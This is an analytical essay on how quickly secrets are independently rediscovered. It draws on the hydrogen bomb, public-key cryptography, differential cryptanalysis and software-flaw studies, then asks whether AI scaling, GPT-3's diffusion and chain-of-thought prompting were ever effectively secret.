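| Britain | October 1952 | about 1955–56 | November 1957 |
| China | October 1964 | late 1965 | June 1967 |
| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 |

Every country got from the idea to a full-scale test in roughly one and a half to two years, because each already had reactors, bomb factories and test sites. The time from the first fission test to the idea varied much more. China needed about a year and France seven. France is the best candidate in nuclear history for a delay caused by keeping a one-sentence idea secret. But part of that delay came from lack of effort, since the French government pressed for a hydrogen bomb only in the mid-1960s.

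The French case also shows that scientists can have the right idea without knowing it is right. Pierre Billaud, a leading scientist in the French programme, recalled that when Michel Carayol proposed the solution in April 1967, his colleagues were not immediately convinced. In September William Cook, a senior British weapons scientist, told the French little more than that they were on the right track, and they then concentrated on Carayol's proposal.

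Espionage explains less of the Soviet success here than it does for the fission bomb. British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950, a year before Ulam and Teller had the idea, so he could pass on mostly the approach that failed. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that Soviet physicists got the decisive clue from the fallout of the American test of November 1952. Yuli Khariton, who had led the Soviet weapons laboratory, replied that Soviet fallout collection was then too poor to yield anything useful. Nobody disputes that Soviet physicists learned from the size of the explosion that some design worked.

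How Britain reached the idea is still unclear, because some records remain secret. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and studied the fallout from other countries' tests. According to Chinese accounts, Yu Min's group reached the idea through a few months of calculation in Shanghai in the autumn of 1965. Some American writers suspect that Fuchs helped China after his release from prison, but the evidence is weak.

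The public learned the idea later than any of these governments did. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little training in physics, worked it out from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*. In March the US government obtained a court order blocking publication. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information by another amateur, Charles Hansen. By going to court, the government had confirmed that Morland was broadly right, which the article alone could not have proved.

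The idea had stayed out of print for 28 years, and publishing it changed little. North Korea probably tested a hydrogen bomb in 2017, and India says it tested one in 1998, though many foreign experts doubt it. No other country is known to have joined the five that already had the idea. Most governments lack the fission bomb they would need first, and many that could build one have chosen not to.

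### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need by using different keys for locking and unlocking. Anyone may know the locking key, as long as nobody can feasibly work out the unlocking key from it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, but he had no practical way to build one. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the product. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method that lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging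 public messages.

Outside the agency, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a form of the idea in the autumn of 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general concept in November 1976, together with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found what was essentially Cocks's system, now called RSA. The general idea therefore stayed exclusive to GCHQ for nearly five years and unpublished for nearly seven. Cocks's solution stayed exclusive for about three and a half years and Williamson's for about two. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, 20 years after the MIT discovery.

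The historical dispute is about who was first. Former officials of the US National Security Agency (NSA) have suggested that the agency had the idea in the 1960s, but no public document proves this. Nobody has shown that anything leaked from GCHQ to the American inventors.

GCHQ gained little from its lead. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and the agency did not deploy the idea before others published it. Widespread commercial use came only in the 1990s, with cheap computers and the web. If Ellis had published in 1970, academics would have had longer to improve the method, but the public would probably not have used it much earlier.

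### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, or DES. By 1974 its designers knew of a powerful attack on such ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and patterns in how the encrypted versions differ can reveal the key. The designers arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. The NSA already knew of the attack, and at its request IBM kept both the attack and the reasons for the tables' design secret.

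Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the attack in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. They found that DES withstood it surprisingly well, but that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that the tables had been designed to resist the attack. The secret had lasted about 16 years, or longer counting from the NSA's own discovery, whose date is not public.

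The government published the DES tables, the product of this secret, in 1975, and outsiders could see that somebody had chosen them according to undisclosed rules. Many suspected a hidden weakness. For 15 years nobody published the correct explanation, that the tables protected against an attack the critics had not thought of. Experts can therefore study a result with suspicion without discovering the idea behind it.

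Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret more than twice as long as public-key cryptography, although both were secrets of the same decade and the same small profession. The most likely reason is that outsiders already wanted what public-key cryptography offered. Anyone thinking about computer networks ran into the problem of sharing keys with strangers, whereas few people outside the intelligence agencies were trying to break the type of cipher that differential cryptanalysis attacks. Academic cryptography hardly existed in 1974, but by the late 1980s it had its own conferences and new ciphers to attack.

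### Measured rediscovery of software flaws

Famous cases don't give a reliable rate, because there are few of them and people remember the unusual ones. Software flaws that let intruders into computers are more useful, because each is a small secret that somebody else can find independently, and there are thousands of dated examples. Intelligence agencies face the same decision as the holder of an idea, since they can keep a flaw for their own use or tell the software's maker, who will then fix it.

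Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws, from a research group's private stock. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 percent of the flaws in the stock over 90 days, 5.76 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years, and no feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long its exploit would last.

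These figures don't fit a single constant rate, because 5.76 percent a year would imply an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9. The yearly figure comes from checking a stock of flaws at regular intervals, while the 6.9 years comes from following individual flaws. Ablon and Bogart note that when outsiders did find a flaw, they often did so within the first year. The flaws that survive the first year are probably harder to find, as one would expect if rates of rediscovery differ a lot between secrets.

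Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate in public records. Of 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two independent parties. The share was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. These figures correct an earlier version that had counted some automatically generated duplicates in Chrome's records as independent finds.

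Part of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public found flaws that one skilled private group already had. Herr and colleagues asked how often any two parties reported the same flaw, and people who hunt for rewards in popular open-source programs often use the same tools on the same code. The private group's flaws may also have been harder to find, since they were good enough to build an attack on and mostly in closed-source software. An intelligence agency's secrets are probably more like those flaws, though Herr and colleagues doubt that anyone outside the agencies knows enough to say.

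Both studies miss some rediscoveries. After a fix comes out, people have little reason to report the same flaw again, so the count in public records stops within weeks or months. Herr and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw that sat in OpenSSL for years until two teams found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only one team. Ablon and Bogart could see only what became public, so they would have missed a foreign agency that found a flaw and said nothing. Even so, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, an honest government review would seldom lead to disclosure.

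### What AI has done to those rates

Both studies describe a time when people did the searching with fairly simple tools, which is no longer the case. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities, counted 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of distinct people and organizations credited with finding them rose from 3,987 to 10,326. Most records don't list the tool the finder used, so the survey can't determine how much of either increase is due to AI.

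Developers report many more collisions. They usually keep a privately reported flaw secret for an agreed period, the embargo, while they prepare a fix. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs are reported by more than one person. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October, and attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

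Bagnall's estimate of a third is an impression from one project, and he doesn't say what period it covers. If a third of flaws were rediscovered within a 90-day embargo, the rate of rediscovery would be about 1.6 per year and the average secret would last seven months, less than a tenth of the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found.

Experiments suggest that the collisions happen partly because different searchers now use similar models. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found and asked ten small, cheap models to find them again. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. The researchers told the models which files to examine, so the test doesn't measure how often outsiders would find the flaws without that hint. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85 percent of the known flaws that a model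 found turned up in all five repeated scans, compared with 14 percent of its other reports. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports less overlap, with 35 to 83 percent of the real flaws found in either of a model's two runs appearing in both.

Flaws that are harder to find stay exclusive for longer. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three publicly available models the right files for six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. But such a lead may not last long. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, appeared four months after partners got Mythos and produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos.

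The same thing could happen to research ideas if many laboratories ask similar models the same questions. Nobody has measured whether it does, and a flaw in a known program is easier to look for than an idea nobody has had yet.

### Which secrets lasted

| Secret | First holder | Who reached it next | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris and New York, March 1939 | Each found it independently | Weeks at most |
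| Plutonium should undergo fission | Turner, May 1940 | Weizsäcker, July 1940 | 2 months |
| Pure graphite works in a reactor | Fermi and Anderson, spring 1940 | Hanle, 1941 (disputed) | About 1 year |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, March 1951 | Soviet Union, spring 1954 | 3 years |
| | | Britain, about 1955–56 | 4–5 years |
| | | China, late 1965 | Over 14 years |
| | | France, April 1967 | 16 years |
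| | | The public, 1979 | 28 years |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Merkle, 1974; Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 5–7 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3½ years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |
| Exploits in a private stock | A research group, 2002–16 | Anyone who made the flaw public | 6.9 years on average (Ablon and Bogart) |

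The table probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because it can't include secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered or revealed. But some of the longest lags overstate the effect of secrecy. China arrived at the idea more than 14 years after the Americans did, but only about a year after its own first fission test, and it could have done little with the idea before that test.

Secrets tend to come out sooner when more people are searching, but a few searchers can be enough. The secret of the neutrons lasted only weeks with two groups working on it, because the question was obvious to both and the experiment was cheap. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret while only a handful of people outside government studied such ciphers, and it came out once an academic field had formed. The number of people finding software flaws has grown much faster, with two and a half times as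 many credited in 2026 as in the year before.

Visible results had a less consistent effect on how long a secret lasted. Soviet physicists learned from the American test of 1952 that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and they had the idea about 18 months later. But France didn't have it until April 1967, even though it could see that three other countries had tested successfully, and outsiders took 15 years to work out the idea behind the published DES tables. GCHQ revealed no results, and outsiders still caught up within seven years.

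Outsiders' motive to look seems to explain more of the table than either of these. Merkle, Diffie and Hellman wanted strangers to be able to communicate securely, so they were working on Ellis's problem without having heard of him. French physicists had the training and the bombs for years, but they found the answer only after their government made it a priority. With so few cases, we can't cleanly separate motive from the number of people searching, since a problem that many people want to solve also attracts more searchers. But a secret seems to last longest when outsiders don't yet want what it would give them, and its holder can do little to keep them from wanting it.

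## Was scaling ever a secret, and what held others back?

Researchers mostly didn't try to keep scaling secret, unlike the people who first had the ideas behind the hydrogen bomb and public-key cryptography. OpenAI published its main evidence in January 2020, four months before it announced GPT-3, the language model that made the idea famous. Researchers elsewhere had published similar evidence even earlier. Several companies had the chips and the money to build such a model, so secrecy about the idea can't explain why a year passed before anybody else announced one.

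### What people knew before GPT-3

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, wrote an early statement of the idea called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He dated it to 2017 but also said that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had just come out, which would make it 2018. He argued in it that clever new methods matter little and that only about seven things matter a lot. Five of them were the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any size. The other two concerned keeping the numbers stable during training. The hypothesis covered AI in general, including robots and game-playing programs.

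The document seems to have stayed inside OpenAI, and it isn't publicly known how many people read it. Its contents were not exclusive to OpenAI for long, if they ever were. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that errors fell along regular curves in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They wrote that the belief that bigger models and training sets improve accuracy was already widespread. In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* showed that the compute behind the largest AI results was growing about tenfold each year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In March 2019, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods which exploit more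 computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then supplied the numbers. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their prediction error, or loss. If data and training time are not the bottleneck, the loss $L$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

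$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so it cuts the loss by 5 percent. That sounds like a poor return, but it adds up. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor GPT-2, and the formula gives $117^{-0.076} \approx 0.70$, a cut of 30 percent. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was about to stop.

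The formula predicts a model's loss, though, not whether the model will be useful enough to sell. Nobody could tell from the curve whether a model with 30 percent less loss would write working software or only slightly more sensible text. Even Amodei, who had seen the evidence from inside, recalls putting the odds at about 50 percent in 2019, and he thought that was far more optimistic than anyone else's estimate. If the document had leaked, a rival would have received an argument that its author was unsure of.

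### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and said that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It held back the product, withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code, but published a paper describing the model and how it had collected the training text. It also released a small version of about 120 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

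Others had caught up by then. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a replication trained on computers that Google lent to researchers for free. He planned to publish the model, which turned out to be weaker than the original, but kept it to himself after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He later helped found the research collective EleutherAI and then Conjecture, the company whose infohazard policy treats even the use of a published technique as a possible secret. The Israeli company AI21 Labs trained a similar model and followed OpenAI's release schedule out of respect for its colleagues there, although it thought the risks didn't justify the delay.

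In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a full-size replication. It took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided for free. Two groups that could have published the model had held it back, but a third published it, as the unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect. Gokaslan later said that a high school student could have done it with enough money and the training code that the chip company Nvidia had released.

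OpenAI's caution delayed people who wanted to run a model of this size by about six months, from February to August. It didn't delay the spread of the idea, which was in the paper, and may even have drawn attention to it, because newspapers around the world reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release.

### A dull paper and a popular demonstration

OpenAI probably finished training GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, around October 2019 and published the paper on 28 May 2020. According to a senior employee, OpenAI waited partly out of concern about hastening more advanced AI, though the employee added that a delay of a few months hardly counts. OpenAI also tried to avoid hype in the paper and skipped the blog post that usually accompanied its big results.

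This seems to have worked for about seven weeks. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, described the announcement in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) as having "sunk almost without a trace". Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak until 11 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun letting selected outsiders use the model over the internet, and they were posting examples on Twitter, including some of GPT-3 writing working software. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July. The paper had contained the idea, the evidence and most of the settings, but people became excited when they saw what the model could do.

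Gwern used GPT-3 to argue for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple networks become steadily more intelligent when people make them much larger and train them on enough varied data. Gwern admitted to being surprised too, having expected progress to slow before 100 billion parameters. Google and DeepMind, then Google's separate AI laboratory, both had the staff, hardware and budget to build GPT-3 first, but Gwern argued that they didn't because they didn't believe in scaling. In Gwern's view, Google's researchers were too focused on products, DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence from parts that it still had to invent one by one, and both lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern could not find any other published dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every word, with more than 17 billion parameters.

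Gwern concluded that few organisations were likely to change course, let alone start an arms race. That was wrong, and already out of date for DeepMind, which trained the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later.

In an online discussion in the summer of 2020, a commenter explained why Google and DeepMind had not scaled up. One reader doubted that the comment should get much attention, because it amounted to a persuasive essay for competing with OpenAI. Another replied that any technology executive could wonder why a competitor had an ability that their own company lacked. A third compared the situation to that of carmakers, who had been able to think "we should switch to electric cars" for 15 years, though most had barely begun. If the comparison holds, hearing a simple idea is a small part of acting on it, and an outsider who repeats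 it probably adds little.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), by Ben Cottier, followed what happened next. The study took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Cottier called a dense language model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained with compute comparable to GPT-3's or greater. In practice, the threshold was $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

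Cottier studied nine models closely, including GPT-3. Seven met the definition, and the other two, PanGu-α from Huawei and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, were clearly weaker. A broader search found nine GPT-3-like models that other developers had built before May 2022. They were DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, Naver's HyperCLOVA, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing NLG, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

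| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | Nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | August 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | October 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
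| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | Anyone |

The parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, written during this wave, warned that the larger models were not necessarily better than GPT-3. PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, but Huawei trained it on too little text for its size.

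The first model to beat GPT-3 was Gopher, which existed seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first that the public heard about was HyperCLOVA, after twelve months. The first successful deliberate copy was OPT-175B, after 23 months, which was also the first whose weights many outsiders could obtain.

Cottier distinguished four ways a model can spread. In open publication, its developers make it available. In replication, someone trains a new model with the same design and gets within 2 percent of the original's scores. In incremental research, someone changes the method a little and gets a comparable or better model. The fourth is independent discovery. All nine models from before May 2022 came from incremental research. This makes sense, since a company that spends millions of dollars would rather announce a bigger model, or one that works in Korean, than a copy of someone else's. After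 OPT-175B, open publication took over, because more people could download that model than had ever built one like it. Cottier found no case of a leaked or stolen model of this kind, though a successful theft might have gone unnoticed.

The developers in all nine close studies published their design and training settings, which are a large part of the recipe. Cottier estimates that knowing the settings saves about 8 percent of the compute needed for a copy. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training code, and Cottier's best guess is that this delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. EleutherAI lost about another four weeks because it had no ready-made dataset. These estimates are rough, but the delays are all small compared with the 23 months a successful copy took.

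The published recipe also contained a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind found through its Chinchilla project that data should grow about as fast as the model. Cottier calculated that a model built by that rule would have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute and 15 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. Rivals that followed OpenAI's advice in 2020 and 2021 therefore built much larger models than they needed. They might have done no worse if OpenAI had published only the advice to make models bigger, without its formulas.

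### Who lacked the insight and who lacked the money

Cottier found that different groups were missing different things. Google and DeepMind already had the computing power, engineers and data, but lacked insight into how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably it would improve with size. After learning this from GPT-3, they built their own models. DeepMind, which had been paying more attention to scaling, took seven months. Google took about 18 months, by Cottier's estimate, to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

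The main obstacle for everyone else was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million and the whole project's compute $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run of OPT-175B and $6 million in total, mostly because Nvidia's newer chips did much more computation per dollar. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Expertise could replace some of the compute. By May 2022, only a few leading laboratories could have produced a model like GPT-3 with $2 million, but four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with $10 million.

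Cottier was 85 percent confident that in the two years after GPT-3, nobody had publicly built a comparable model without a well-funded AI company leading or joining the project. No university managed it alone. Some groups that lacked the money found sponsors. The computing firm CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its machines for free as a way of testing them, and French research agencies paid about €3 million for the training of BLOOM. Cottier ranks such sponsorship second among the factors that sped up the spread of such models, behind publicity about what GPT-3 could do and ahead of free software for training large models.

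Google and DeepMind had the resources all along, so $R$ in the earlier delay formula was effectively zero for them, and when they started depended on when they came to believe the idea. A university could have believed in scaling in 2017 and still lacked the resources to train a model like GPT-3 in 2021.

### Doubts about the study

Cottier warns that many of the estimates could be several times too high or too low. The conclusions come from a few cases in one area of AI, and some rest more on intuition than on evidence. Most of the research ended in August 2022. In January 2023, Cottier added a correction saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely much less capable than GPT-3. OPT-175B had scored within about 2 percent of GPT-3 on 14 standard tests, but people who used both models for practical tasks found it notably worse. It was therefore more than 23 months before outsiders could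 download a model as capable as GPT-3.

Readers on the forum where Cottier posted the study pointed out that it could miss unannounced models. One guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding. That would be an unusual case of diffusion, since some of GPT-3's creators founded the company. The concern is reasonable, because anyone counting models in the autumn of 2021 would have missed Gopher, the best one at the time. Undisclosed models can only make the true lag among rich companies shorter than the measured one. They hardly affect the finding about poorer groups, which had no hidden computing clusters.

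Critics also objected to Cottier's treatment of EleutherAI as having tried and failed to replicate GPT-3. They said EleutherAI chose to stop at 20 billion parameters, so its smaller model doesn't show that it lacked the skill to go further. The dispute is partly about whether stopping for lack of chips counts as a choice. Sid Black, who contributed most to training the model, told Cottier that the group would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips, and later put the chance that it had the necessary talent at 40 to 50 percent. A shortage of chips remains the best explanation for the model's size, and nobody suggests that EleutherAI was missing an idea.

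Commenters also asked whether GPT-3 was typical. Image generators spread much faster. In 2022, a small company released Stable Diffusion within months of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and it was about as good. It needed roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute, on chips up to six times as efficient. That fits Cottier's account, in which cost explains most of the delay, but it also means that GPT-3's 23 months can't be used to predict how fast cheaper ideas spread.

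### Would withholding it have delayed anyone?

If OpenAI had kept the scaling laws paper secret but still released GPT-3, its rivals would probably have been delayed only slightly. Baidu's researchers had published the same kind of curve two years earlier, and no race had followed. No other laboratory announced a much larger model in the four months between OpenAI's two papers, although four months is barely enough time to train and test one. GPT-3 also showed that the curve continued, so rivals would have learned the scaling laws paper's main lesson from the model.

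Withholding GPT-3 as well would have mattered more. Cottier's best guess is that without the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for someone else to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier bases this partly on GPT-3 arriving about 11 months earlier than the growth of training runs at the time would have suggested. A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, considered it impressive engineering but not surprising. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3's existence sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, but the first estimate is based on this one, so the two aren't independent.

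An average of six months corresponds to a rediscovery rate $L$ of 2 per year, far higher than the rates for ordinary scientific findings. If a rival will commit resources only once it has the idea, keeping the idea secret delays the rival by the full six months. If the rival needs two more years to find the money whether or not it has the idea, the same rate gives an average delay of $e^{-4}/2$ years, or about three days. Google and DeepMind were close to the first case. A university laboratory was closer to the second, though GPT-3's fame also brought in some of the sponsors.

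People who changed jobs would have limited the delay too. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019 and told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon afterwards, months before either paper. Irving said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but it did not start the work. Anthropic's founders already knew about scaling when they left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Withholding papers is the easiest way to keep an insight from spreading, but papers were probably not the most important way these two laboratories learned about scaling.

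It is harder to judge what would have happened if OpenAI had published the dull paper and never let outsiders try the model. The general public would hardly have noticed GPT-3 in 2020. Specialists at DeepMind would have read the paper anyway, and Cottier could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the publicity influenced them. The demonstration may have made more difference further away. GPT-3 accounted for a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country, with South Korea second and the United States seventeenth, and Chinese and Korean companies were the first to announce models of its size. This is only weak evidence, because the people who use Google in China are an unusual group. Companies in both countries also had their own reasons to build large models. VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model* (2021) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder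 of Anthropic, on countries wanting models that represent their own culture. The same article reports that even in 2021 some experts thought such large models did little to advance research.

All this suggests that the idea of scaling was worth almost nothing as a secret, while evidence that it led to something useful was worth perhaps a half-year lead over the richest rivals. OpenAI could not easily have kept that evidence secret for long because, as Gwern points out, it had no rich parent company like DeepMind's. It had to earn or raise the money for each larger model, so it needed to show investors and customers what the previous one could do.

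OpenAI and DeepMind did keep results quiet for shorter periods. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly but doesn't say by how much. OpenAI's delay probably did, since DeepMind and Google were still waiting to be convinced. The case is weaker for DeepMind's delay, because at least three other developers announced models of similar size during it. The delay mostly deprived them of DeepMind's more detailed lessons about training.

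### Closed reports and the lag since then

In 2022 Cottier thought it 70 percent likely that the leading developers would publish less, and they soon did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety. But OpenAI still advertised that scaling worked, reporting that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

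Rivals did not take noticeably longer to match GPT-4 than they had taken to match GPT-3. Google announced a model of roughly GPT-4's quality in December 2023, nine months after the report, and Anthropic released one in March 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, followed after 16 months, in July 2024. GPT-3 had come with a detailed paper, yet the first comparable model was announced 12 months later, and one that anyone could download took more than 23 months. But far more money and people had entered the field by 2023, especially after ChatGPT, and without them the closed report might have held rivals back for longer. So the comparison doesn't show that hiding the recipe was useless, only that any delay it caused was too small to outweigh the added money and people.

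In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. Lbath and colleagues compared how well GLM 5.3 and Claude Mythos could exploit software flaws, and put the lag at about four months. One test of one skill may understate the overall lag. Developers of downloadable models can also train them on the leading models' answers, so they don't have to rediscover every trick. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead over downloadable models is larger than any comparison of public models suggests.

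## Did the slow spread of chain-of-thought prompting delay anything?

Most groups that wanted a model like GPT-3 couldn't afford one, but chain-of-thought prompting costs almost nothing once the model exists. Players of a text adventure game were using it within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to its first users, but the paper that made it famous didn't appear until 18 months later, in January 2022. AI safety researchers later argued about whether this delay slowed AI development. If it did, keeping an inexpensive idea obscure can slow AI development.

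### From a game to a paper

Early users of GPT-3 found that it failed at most simple multiplication when they asked for the answer directly, but could often manage it if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem. Gwern's *Inner Monologue* dates this discovery to July 2020. OpenAI gave direct access to GPT-3 only to people it had approved that summer, but anyone could use the model for about $5 a month through the "Dragon" version of AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists screenshots from the anonymous message board 4chan, where players had asked questions of Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese fantasy series.

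On 17 July a Twitter user called kleptid posted two similar experiments, in one of which GPT-3 checked candidate answers one at a time. Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, then described on LessWrong how to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. Robertson got the sum of 9, 3, 4 and 5 by running two sessions of the game, one to take the first number off the list and one to keep the running total. Along the way GPT-3 gave 5 as the sum of 0 and 4, and after a lesson on carrying it gave 1241 as the sum of 115 and 23. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and thought that anyone patient could reproduce the result in an hour, but two readers had trouble getting the method to work at all.

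Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited both kleptid and Robertson and tried to do without the human guide. They added a sentence to the question, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." GPT-3 then wrote steps by itself, but not always good ones. Asked for $f(f(3))$ where $f(x) = x \cdot x$, it correctly worked out that $f(3) = 9$ but answered 27 instead of 81. Reynolds and McDonell measured accuracy only on translation, so their paper gave other researchers no score showing that written steps improve reasoning.

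The large laboratories published their own versions late in 2021. In October Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, along with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems with written solutions. They trained models to write a full solution before giving the answer. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the test problems this way, but only 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answer. In November Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at Google published *Show Your Work*, in which models wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad". They trained most of their models to do this, but they also tried putting a few worked examples into the prompt of a large model without that training. Its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8 to 20.1 percent.

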